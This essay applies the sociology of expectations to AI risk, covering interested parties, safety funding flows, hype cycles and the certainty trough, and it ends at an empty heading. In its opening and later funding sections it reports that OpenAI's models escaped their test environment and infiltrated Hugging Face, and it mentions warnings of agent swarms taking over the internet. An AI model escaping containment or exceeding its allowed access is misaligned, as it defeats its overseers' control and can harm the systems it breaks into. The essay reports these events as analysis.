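# How Interested Parties' Shared Expectations Shape Perceptions of AI Risk

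## What shared expectations are and who has a stake in AI risk

People who build, fund, regulate or write about a new technology make statements about its future, and others act on those statements long before anyone can check them. The sociology of expectations studies the effects these statements have in the present, such as attracting money and coordinating work. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusual case because some of the people who forecast great benefits from it also forecast great danger, and many of them stand to gain or lose by being believed.

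One such statement spread widely within days in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Its rival OpenAI had revealed that during testing its models broke out of their confined environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quoted a passage in which Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, meaning March 2027 at the earliest, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) could be capable of "taking over the entire internet".

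Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, agreed at once and said he would commit to the kind of outside oversight Amodei had just offered. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also agreed, and AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. On Monday investors sold chip shares. Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent and Advanced Micro Devices 4 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Amodei was not the only cause, and *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) also pointed to oil above $108 a barrel and a ten-year Treasury yield of 5 percent. But high oil prices do not explain why shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which buy the chips, rose that morning while chipmakers' shares fell.

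A minister and many students were acting on similar warnings, though not on Amodei's essay. Asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the risks had grown and that countries must build their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Nearly one in three college students were changing their career plans over AI, according to an August survey taken before Amodei published his essay (Stillman, 2026, *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*).

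### Collective expectations and interested parties

*The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) defines expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities", a definition taken from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). These representations can be hopeful or fearful, correct or incorrect. A *collective expectation* is a statement about a technology's future that circulates so widely that people must reckon with it, whether or not they believe it. For example, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, did not believe in the slowdown because no laboratory had announced a halt to training, but he still worked out for Roytburg which companies a slowdown would hurt. The sociologist Kornelia Konrad, whom Alvial-Palavicino cites, describes how collective expectations come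 to seem self-evident. With time, people may stop asking for reasons to believe them.

An *interested party* is a person or organization whose money, career, standing, mission or political aims depend on which expectation prevails. This is narrower than having a stake in what happens. Everyone has a stake in whether AI kills people, and students have a stake in whether their chosen careers will survive, but these stakes alone don't mean they benefit from other people believing one forecast over another, as Amodei and Nvidia's shareholders do. Calling someone an interested party doesn't mean they are lying, since people can benefit from a view, hold it sincerely and be right.

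*Stakeholder consensus* is agreement among interested parties rather than independent judges. Four heads of competing laboratories showed this kind of consensus when they backed a slowdown in one weekend. So did the more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies who signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. These employees know the models better than almost any outsider, but they also share employers, colleagues and sources of income.

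### How a statement about the future acts on the present

Sociologists call a statement *performative* when it helps bring about what it describes. Their usual example is Moore's law, the forecast that computing power will keep rising while its cost falls. An association of chip companies and researchers issued yearly forecasts and organised the industry's work around them. Firms that believed the schedule had reason to invest in meeting it, if only because their competitors would, and this investment kept the industry on schedule. Alvial-Palavicino treats this as an extreme case that depended on very tight coordination. Elsewhere the effect is looser, researchers can trace it only in hindsight, and most expectations never come true. They can still steer a field, as in the promise-requirement cycle, where an accepted promise becomes a list of tasks and then funded work.

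A warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts. If Amodei's essay persuades companies to slow down and no swarm ever seizes the internet, that will not show that he was wrong.

Studies of the hydrogen car gave the field the terms *enactors* and *selectors*. Bakker, van Lente and Meeus (2011), in *Arenas of expectations for hydrogen technologies*, examined metal hydrides, materials for storing hydrogen on board a vehicle. Enactors promote a particular technology, voicing and maintaining expectations about it. Selectors compare the competing claims and decide which to support. Before there is a market, performance and cost are still unsettled, so selectors have little besides claims to go on. *Competing expectations*, a thesis on the hydrogen car, found that technology developers, the enactors in this case, spread low expectations of rival options along with high expectations of their own.

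*Credible expectations*, a study of the US Department of Energy's hydrogen programme, found that the expectations selectors accepted were supported by three arguments: the progress made so far, a path to higher performance, and an end target that meets a need of society. Amodei's warning similarly combines an incident that had already happened, a rate of improvement, and an outcome that nobody could ignore. Well-built warnings and promises are persuasive for similar reasons, but that doesn't make them true. The energy department's programme was also both enactor and selector, as governments often are. AI laboratories hold a stranger double position, since they promote both the technology and the expectation that it will be dangerous.

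### Where the research came from

Harro van Lente began this line of work with *Promising Technology*, his 1993 doctoral thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. He treats a technological promise as close to a tacit contract, which can draw attention, direct effort and justify action. In 2002 the Expectations Network brought together scholars from sociology, economics, innovation studies, and science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies produce knowledge and machines. The network's early examples of fields that rely on visionary claims included stem cells and nanotechnology. Borup, Nik Brown, Konrad and van Lente set out the common ground in a 2006 overview.

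In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) urged researchers to move "from looking into the future to looking at the future". Looking into the future means asking, for example, whether a swarm of agents will be able to take over the internet by September 2027. Looking at it means asking who repeated that forecast, what they wanted from it, and what changed after it spread. Foresight, which uses formal methods to set out possible futures, is the first kind of work. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* contrasts it with the sociology of expectations, which studies the informal forecasts that people make and pass around.

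Brown and Michael developed this idea by studying xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal tissues and organs into people. They drew on documents going back two decades or more, interviews with researchers, surgeons and policymakers, and focus groups with the public. Disputes in the field centred on two competing dangers: the patient's body rejecting an organ from an animal too unlike a human, and a disease that may cross between species when the animal is too similar. Brown and Michael examined how people remember earlier forecasts and use those memories, as a critic does when citing old failed predictions about AI to dismiss a new one. They also linked people's confidence to their distance from the research, a relationship that the "certainty trough" describes more precisely.

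### Who has a stake in what people believe about AI

The **laboratories** can gain or lose from shared expectations about AI. The expectation that AI will be powerful brings them capital, staff and customers. The expectation that it will be dangerous may bring rules that slow them down, but it can also favour the company that looks most careful. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic describes building a technology it thinks potentially very dangerous as "a calculated bet" that having safety-focused laboratories at the frontier is better than the alternative. The bet makes sense only to people who accept that powerful AI is coming regardless and that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Some of what Amodei says is less convenient for his company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered a January essay in which he counted AI companies themselves among the risks, and in June he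 asked for binding, aviation-style regulation of the most advanced models. Such rules would constrain Anthropic, though they might constrain a smaller competitor more.

**Chipmakers** have a simpler stake, because their revenue comes from their customers' spending. Three days after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's chief executive argued against slowing down, saying "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

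**Investors** as a group had much to lose from a slowdown. Optimism about AI had been the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). Individually, they could profit from either expectation if they moved early. Luria reasoned that if progress slowed, the large cloud companies would stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they had. Dan Ives, another analyst, expected companies that were behind, such as Meta, to use the pause to catch up.

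**Governments** want economic growth, security and advantage over other states, and they answer to voters if something goes wrong. US President Donald Trump responded to the call for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Trump and his allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving, which means one interested party was questioning the motives of another.

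**Safety organisations and their funders** depend on an expectation of danger for donations, recruits and government attention, and would lose their mission if the danger came to look small. **Academic critics** of the industry, who study bias, surveillance and labour conditions, compete with them for grants and official attention, and get less of both when talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. **Journalists and authors** need readers. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, opened a CNN story with a mother who stopped on the way home from her children's school as she scrolled through insiders' warnings of extinction. Hopeful stories also attract readers. Brown and Michael observe that reporters and scientific institutions alike present slow, uncertain research as a "breakthrough", and that the promised advances have often failed to materialise.

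### Three families of narrative

These parties' accounts of AI risk overlap. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts the main ones into three families: existential risk, the view that AI may destroy humanity; acceleration, the view that the real danger is holding AI back; and critical scholarship, which puts present harms first. The paper's guiding concept is the "sociotechnical imaginary", Sheila Jasanoff's term for a vision of a desirable future that a group shares and institutions help sustain.

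For each family, they read one manifesto-like text closely and asked the same four groups of questions about it. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established safety organisation, represents existential risk. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents acceleration, which has few formal organisations. The *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the critics.

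| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What future does it foresee or want? | Disempowerment or extinction, unless states halt or strictly control development | Abundance through unlimited growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may refuse it |
| Who matters in society? | All humanity loses if superintelligence is misaligned | Builders and markets drive progress; regulators obstruct it | Communities should share authorship, pay and power |
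| What is technology? | A force that may slip out of human hands | The solution to every material problem | A political tool, never neutral |
| Who can change the course? | States acting together, and soon | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Grassroots movements |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each treats the future as fixed unless the world adopts the remedy it proposes. This is a useful observation about the rhetoric, since presenting a single remedy and limited time to act leaves little room for other policies. It is a weaker criticism of the reasoning. An engineer who says that a bridge will fall unless somebody repairs it is making a conditional forecast, and whether that forecast is too pessimistic depends on the condition of the bridge. MIRI's text also allows for a narrow chance to intervene, and DAIR's expressly rejects inevitability.

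The method also has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. One text per family cannot show how far people within a family disagree. None of the three texts comes from an AI laboratory, so the comparison has no place for a position like Amodei's, which borrows from both the first family and the second. The paper finds similar assumptions in policy, such as the European Union's advance sorting of AI systems into risk classes and a 2023 US order that used computing power as a trigger for oversight. But it does not try to explain whether lobbying, the press or something else brought these assumptions into policy, and a resemblance between a manifesto and a law is poor evidence that one shaped the other. The paper also favors "pragmatic" governance that works from observed harms. It acknowledges the obvious objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no second chance,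 but does not resolve the dispute.

The rest of the sociology of expectations also leaves open whether a forecast is true, because its founders deliberately set prediction aside to study the effects of predictions. Its methods can show that Amodei's forecast moved share prices and that Anthropic had something to gain from it, but not whether AI agents will be able to take over the internet. Even if everything Trump's allies said about self-serving motives is correct, that does not make the agents less capable, just as Trump's wish to stay ahead of China does not make them more dangerous. The chip industry profited from Moore's law, which held for decades, while other industries have profited from forecasts of breakthroughs that never arrived. A speaker's interest may be a reason to give a claim less weight as evidence, but whether the claim is true depends on things like what the models did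 at Hugging Face, which people with no stake in the answer can also examine.

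## How promises and warnings attract money and set agendas

A forecast steers a field only after someone turns it into work that others will pay for. *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), by Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, describes one such case. A membrane here is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Desalination, kidney dialysis and dairy processing all use membranes, but the people who worked on them long belonged to separate trades and disciplines. The label "membrane technology" grouped them into a single field before one existed, and researchers and officials then built a field to match the label.

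### The promise-requirement cycle

The cycle starts when somebody claims to see an opportunity or a threat. Promoters of membranes, for example, could claim that membranes would separate liquids and gases with less energy than distillation, and in many industries. According to Joly and Le Renard (2021), such a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility. Promoters seek legitimacy by presenting the technology as the solution to an important societal problem. For the promise to be credible, the audience must also think that the technology can work.

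Next, the claim reaches an agenda. Dutch policymakers in the 1980s wanted research that would help industry, and membranes suited that aim. Once a ministry lists a technology as a priority, people tend to stop asking whether it will matter and start asking what obstacles it faces. The answers become requirements. Membranes, for example, have to resist clogging and survive heat and solvents, and researchers are now expected to deliver what they promised. *Forceful Futures* (Van Lente, 2000) describes this as a change from promise to requirement.

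A list of requirements gives a sponsor something to pay for. The Dutch government paid for a research programme on membranes, which created what sociologists call a *protected space*, where people have the money and time to work on something that could not yet survive in the market. Outsiders then come under pressure to take a position. A chemical company has to decide whether to join, and a polymer chemist who has never used the word "membrane" has a reason to put it in the next grant application. Good results from the programme support a larger promise, and poor ones can too if researchers present them as showing what the next programme must fix.

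The membrane technology case is good evidence of how the steps connect, but it is poor evidence of how often a claim gets through all of them, because membrane technology did become a field. Any success has a promise somewhere behind it, and claims that never reached an agenda leave fewer documents to study.

### Why sponsors join when they doubt

A sponsor can have good reason to fund a promise it thinks is probably false. Suppose that joining a programme costs *c*, that staying out will cost *L* if the promise is true, and that the sponsor thinks the promise has a probability *p* of being true. Joining makes sense whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If a ministry can join for €20 million and stands to lose €500 million by staying out, joining makes sense at any probability above 4 percent, even for a minister who is 90 percent sure that the promise is empty.

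The sponsor's decision therefore reveals very little about what the sponsor thinks. If ten ministries fund membranes, an observer may conclude that all ten believe in them, but each has shown only that it puts the chance above 4 percent. The threshold also falls as other countries join, because a country has more to lose by staying out when its rivals are in. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, told interviewers that the serious threats to a company's survival probably come from moving too late.

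The same arithmetic applies to a warning, except that *L* is the harm the sponsor fears, and the sponsor must also multiply by the share of that harm the spending could prevent. If *L* is human extinction, a very small *p* is enough to justify a large budget. Supporters of work on extreme risks see this as a good reason to fund it early, and critics reply that a large enough *L* would justify funding almost anything. Both are right about the arithmetic, so the dispute is about whether anyone can defend the values of *p* and the preventable share, and the size of the budget is not evidence for either value.

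### Expectations that fulfil themselves and expectations that collapse

Some expectations come true because people act on them. A rumour that a bank will fail can alone make it fail, because the bank depends on its depositors' confidence. Other expectations depend on physical facts that confidence cannot change, such as whether a membrane clogs. Moore's law was somewhere between the two. The chip industry's shared schedule encouraged firms to invest, which brought smaller transistors sooner, but firms could keep to the schedule only because physics allowed transistors to shrink.

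An expectation collapses when its requirements go unmet for too long, or when sponsors find a rival that looks better. How far it falls depends partly on how vague it was. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on earlier work by van Lente and others to argue that a technology with generic uses survives disappointment better than a narrowly defined product, because its promoters can change the application and keep the promise. Promoters of a broad label can also combine every possible use in one market forecast, as nanotechnology's promoters did.

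The best-known picture of this rise and fall is the hype cycle, which Fenn drew in 1995. A breakthrough triggers publicity, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They drop into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects fail, recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts have told interviewers that they argue over where each technology belongs, although the company calls the chart "an objective map". One analyst called the final placement a "judgment call", and another said that as many as 400 people could take part in negotiating a single chart.

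Few technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle. In 2024 The Economist traced a range of breakthroughs and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Many others spread without those swings. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never recovered. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 onward and found that most of the important technologies of the period had not appeared on them early in their adoption.

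*Modeling Hype* (2026) simulates how expectations, media attention and technical progress feed one another, and its preliminary runs produce an overshoot like Fenn's. This shows that the curve could arise from ordinary feedback, though not that it usually does. Investors who expect a slump in AI followed by a dependable recovery are relying on a pattern that most technologies have not followed, as are critics who take today's excitement as proof that a slump must come.

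### How a warning became a field

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, has gone through the same steps as membranes, starting from a threat. The claim came first, from writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the online forum LessWrong, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. It reached the wider political agenda in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May, Sam Altman warned a US Senate hearing about the technology's dangers.

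Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, examined how the field formed between the first warnings and that hearing. They treat it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and describe four sites where its members build it:

- **Online communities and career advice.** Forums give newcomers a place to learn the arguments, and advisers steer them toward jobs.
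- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely disaster is, which tells others how urgent the work is.
- **Research papers.** These turn a general fear into technical problems that somebody could solve.
- **Prize competitions.** A sponsor names a question and pays for the best answers, which also draws in people from outside.

These activities support one another. Forecasts of early danger give people a reason to change careers, and those who do so write the papers and enter the competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they spread the ideas. Ahmed and colleagues criticise this arrangement, and it does make agreement within the field weaker evidence than the number of people who agree suggests. But most sciences, including physics, recruit students, train them in shared methods and reward work on approved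 problems, and these practices alone don't cast doubt on their findings.

Money sped this up. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX backed the Future Fund, a grant-maker that supported many of the field's organisations, research projects and media efforts. FTX went bankrupt the same year and the fund dissolved. The field kept growing, so it did not depend on that one sponsor, and the bankruptcy provided no new information about AI.

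Sponsors now openly specify the work they want done. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field, describes a call for founders that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, opened in September. The foundation lists the initiatives it wants, offers each new organisation from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn set up, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to whoever starts inspections between rival laboratories, aimed at dangers such as a model escaping from its test environment. Both funders have turned warnings about AI into funded requests for specific work, and someone who thinks the main danger is surveillance at work will have to look for money elsewhere.

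The pressure on outsiders to take a position now extends to politicians and the press. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the contest between political committees over AI before the US midterm elections. Leading the Future, a committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October it reported no new donations for the quarter, while committees that favour safety rules had become a major source of campaign money (see also Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Candidates with no position on AI therefore had reasons to take one. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement plans to spend that sum on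 coverage of AI.

Work funded in response to warnings can produce evidence for further warnings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which has a grant of more than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving. A sceptic might say that a group funded because of alarm about AI was being asked to confirm that alarm. But without the grant, fewer people might have been able to work out what the agents had done, and others can check Redwood's findings.

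### How much money is on each side

Manifund gives estimates for 13 philanthropic funders, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
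| **Sum of the rows** | **about 570** | **about 1,850** |

The sum for 2026 is probably too high. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient's billion covers catastrophic risks in general, Macroscopic's figure includes causes other than AI, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its target. The OpenAI Foundation has not yet published a list of its grants in this area. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, spending has grown very fast. It is also concentrated. Coefficient accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 sum and 54 percent of the 2026 sum, so its view of the danger strongly affects what the field studies.

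Figures for funding outside philanthropy are less complete. Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of over $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be winding it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Two US government research agencies fund university work on controlling and understanding AI, with awards of about $1.5 million each. These figures exclude the laboratories' own safety teams, which may cost more than several of these programmes together.

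Far more money goes to AI capabilities than to safety. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a single round in April 2025, about 70 times what the listed philanthropies gave that whole year. OpenAI and its partners also announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, with President Trump's endorsement. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold shares worth about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was some 44 times the safety total for the year. The comparison is rough, since companies also spend what they raise on products, sales and safety work, and money announced for a project has not necessarily been spent. No reasonable correction would close the gap, but the gap is not evidence that the promises about AI are truer than the warnings.

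Much of the money for AI safety also comes from the success of the companies that safety work is meant to scrutinise. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that outside scrutiny of AI would then rise and fall with the companies' valuations. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading laboratories were to lose, say, 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One of them passed on an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, depend heavily on AI.

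This complicates the charge that safety groups warn of danger to raise money. A group that frightens donors may win a larger share of the grants, but if its warnings slow the industry, the donors may have less to give. Some funders have tried to remove their financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient says that when it invests in AI companies it will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity, and Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees.

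### Deep hype and the test of later events

Belsunces Gonçalves offers an explanation for how the promise of AI can attract so much capital for so long. Ordinary hype fades within a few years because people eventually see the product. *Deep hype*, the paper's term, is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined date. Because there is no date, nobody can check the promise yet and investors have no clear moment to give up. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can do any intellectual task a human can.

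The paper attributes AGI's staying power to several kinds of uncertainty. Researchers disagree about what "general" means. Promoters describe its uses so broadly that they include curing diseases, ending scarcity and destroying humanity. Its value is also unclear. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. The predicted arrival date keeps changing, in ways that the paper says often reflect funding cycles and competition. "Sociotechnical fictions", imagined things that borrow authority from real science, make AGI seem close enough to invest in.

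Some forecasts in the paper are specific. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. Demis Hassabis said in June 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Anyone can check these forecasts in a few years if the forecasters say what would count as AGI. The two dates come from different people, so the difference between them doesn't show that either forecaster moved a date. To show that funding drives the dates, someone would have to follow individual forecasters and compare their revisions with their companies' fundraising.

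Some of the promises can already be checked against results. In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AGI could help discover new scientific knowledge. In October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, and the company published a computer-checked version of the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

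Belsunces Gonçalves cites several researchers who held that current methods could not lead to AGI, and these results count against the more sweeping versions of that view. They also weaken the idea that investors have had only fictions to go on, though that idea holds up better for the largest claims. No proof or software benchmark can confirm that AI will bring abundance for everyone or let people "colonize the galaxy", as Hassabis put it, and a laboratory can easily use success at mathematics to make those outcomes sound closer than they are. Undated warnings of extinction call for the same caution. A forecast that nobody can check yet may still be true, but its supporters can't cite the fact that nobody has disproved it as evidence.

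### How the agenda moved on LessWrong

If visible capabilities affect what people worry about, the change should show up in what they write. Researchers looked for this change in a mixed-methods study of 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They first read a sample closely and found two ways of discussing danger. "Abstract" posts reasoned about future superintelligence and sudden extinction. "Tangible" posts dealt with what people could do with existing systems, such as writing malware.

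They then wrote 32 model sentences for each type and used a program to score how closely each post resembled them. On 40 posts that three people had also classified, the program matched their agreed answer 85 percent of the time. The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent after it. A stricter analysis, which dropped posts that were hard to classify with the program, still showed a clear shift, with an effect of 0.41 standard deviations. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 had a smaller effect, which disappeared under the strictest settings.

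Most authors wrote posts that leaned each way, so the forum had not split into two camps. It kept its original concern, with about 60 percent of posts still leaning toward the abstract. The study does not show how much of the change came from old members changing their interests and how much from newcomers. It also has no comparison group, and its pre-GPT-4 period includes the months after ChatGPT's release, so the effects of the two releases are hard to separate.

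Still, the timing suggests that a product anyone could try helped move the agenda of a community that had been discussing AI risk for over a decade. That shift could reflect a response to evidence or to fashion. Funding is similarly ambiguous, because sponsors pay for claims that turn out to be wrong as well as right. Governments funded both membranes, which now do most of the world's desalination, and hydrogen cars, which very few people drive.

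## Who is most confident, and why

Because sponsors pay for false claims as well as true ones, someone judging a claim may prefer to ask the people who know the technology best. The people who produce knowledge about a technology often doubt it more than the people who rely on it. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to expect that those who know a technology best trust it most and that strangers fear it.

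### The shape of the trough

The *certainty trough* is a curve that plots how uncertain people are about a piece of knowledge against how far they are from the place where researchers produce it, such as a laboratory or a test range. Uncertainty is high among the people closest to the work, who run the experiments. It is lowest among users, who are committed to the technology but take the results from others. It rises again among the people farthest away, who distrust the institutions behind the technology or have committed themselves to a rival.

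MacKenzie had earlier written a history of nuclear missile guidance, and missiles illustrate the pattern clearly. Engineers who test a guidance system know how few missiles they have fired and how much they must assume about routes they have never tried. An officer planning an attack may see only a single accuracy figure. A supporter of bombers, which could lose funding if the missiles are accurate, has a good reason to ask where that figure came from.

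Users have fewer doubts than makers partly because they never hear most of the makers' doubts. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, followed biotechnology claims from the laboratory to the newspaper. In the laboratory, researchers have to decide whether an instrument worked, what a result means and whether something else could explain it. They keep a few of these doubts as qualifications in their journal article, but the press release omits most of them. An investor or minister who reads about the result cannot easily see the decisions behind it.

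Some doubts still appear in the legal text of press releases. In January 2000 PE Corporation, the parent of the gene-sequencing company Celera Genomics, ended a press release by warning that Celera's business plan had no precedent and that the value of some of its genetic data was uncertain. Companies add such warnings to protect themselves if investors sue over a failed forecast, so the wording may reflect lawyers' caution more than researchers' worries.

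MacKenzie drew the trough as a sketch of what several studies suggested. It has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how much more weight an engineer's opinion deserves than an officer's. People at the two high ends can also express the same doubt in the same words for different reasons. An engineer may doubt the missile because of a known fault, while a supporter of bombers may doubt it for budget reasons.

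### The pig organs expected in 1996

Brown and Michael used the trough to interpret their interviews and focus groups on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. The field had fallen into disrepute until researchers learned to add human genes to pigs, which they hoped would make the human immune system accept the pigs' organs. In the early 1990s one of the main British companies in the field expected to start clinical trials in 1996.

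Everyone talked about one obstacle, hyperacute rejection, in which the patient's immune system attacks a new organ almost immediately. A government regulator remembered thinking that everything after it would be "plain sailing". The regulator's committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because people had whole organs in mind and not, for example, animal cells for treating brain disease. Researchers found ways to overcome hyperacute rejection, but a commercial scientist told Brown and Michael that other immune barriers came after it.

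By the time of the interviews, people who had once believed in the 1996 timetable found it naive. A prominent researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig heart at fifty, and claimed never to have understood the optimism. The researcher also pointed to a drug company's interest in selling medicines that suppress the immune system. A kidney surgeon blamed a prominent scientist for raising hopes too high, but admitted to "being wise after the event". Kidney patients' associations had pushed hard for the technology, then lowered their expectations as they learned about the obstacles.

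The interviews recorded people's memories after the forecast had failed, and those who now say they never understood the optimism may have shared it at the time. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people explain a disappointment than of how confident each person was in 1993.

Brown's article, which draws on the same project, describes the harm this confidence did. Experiments on primates for xenotransplantation were among the most severe that British law allowed, and a member of the regulatory body thought people had understated the harm to macaques and greatly overestimated the benefits. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the British company developing the pigs, almost overnight, as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. Following van Lente, Brown argues that such collapses are sudden because promoters make stronger promises as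 the problems grow, until they can't keep doing so.

### Why stem cells seemed different

Brown and Michael asked whether the same would happen in newer fields. Embryonic stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue, were attracting the kind of hope that pig organs had ten years earlier. The kidney surgeon expected them to advance quite quickly and saw no reason to expect the same biological obstacles. The surgeon called putting a pig kidney into a person "an unnatural thing to do", but thought stem cells worked with nature. The chair of a national kidney patients' organisation said patients, too, thought stem cells had overtaken pig organs, partly because growing human cells sounded simpler.

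A researcher with a leading role at the Roslin Institute, the Scottish centre that cloned Dolly the sheep, disagreed. The researcher said stem cells would run into the same "brick walls" as gene therapy, which had already disappointed people, because scientists in any new field are under pressure to exaggerate to raise money.

The trough could explain the surgeon's inconsistency. The surgeon had worked on the immunology of pig transplants and knew their problems in detail, but was less familiar with stem cells. The Roslin researcher is harder to place. Brown and Michael put this interviewee close to primary research, so the doubts may have come from direct knowledge of the work. But stem cells also competed with animal transplants for money and attention, and a scientist from animal biotechnology might have doubted them as a rival. The theory is hard to refute because a sceptic can nearly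 always be placed at one end of the curve or the other. To test it, someone would have to record how close people are to the research before asking what they believe.

The Roslin researcher was closer to the truth about the timing. The first clinical trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells did not begin until 2010.

Users can also lose confidence after repeated disappointments. Brown quotes a discussion group of people with Parkinson's disease who hoped to benefit from animal cells or stem cells and followed the news closely. They no longer trusted announcements of breakthroughs, because so many earlier ones had disappeared. One of them suggested keeping such news out of the general press until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use. Brown and Michael therefore redraw the trough as narrower for a technology that has disappointed people, with fewer of them left at the bottom,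 where confidence is highest.

### The scientist as a user

The scientists who made the boldest promises about pig organs are hard to fit to the trough. They were as close to the work as anyone, so they should have been among the most doubtful. Brown and Michael answer that the same scientist can be both a researcher, who produces knowledge and sees what is wrong with it, and an entrepreneur, who uses that knowledge to attract investment and speaks with a user's certainty. A scientist may switch between these roles many times in a week without feeling any contradiction.

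The arrangement still distributes the risks unfairly. A company's founders gain as soon as a promise raises the share price, and they can move on to a newer field if the promise fails. Investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the losses. Brown and Michael conclude that little in this system restrains exaggeration.

Their amendment may explain too much. If an analyst attributes every doubt to the researcher and every confident statement to the entrepreneur, no statement could count against the theory. The theory becomes testable if the analyst first sorts statements by audience. If it is right, the same person should sound more certain about the same result to investors than to colleagues.

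### When the promise came back

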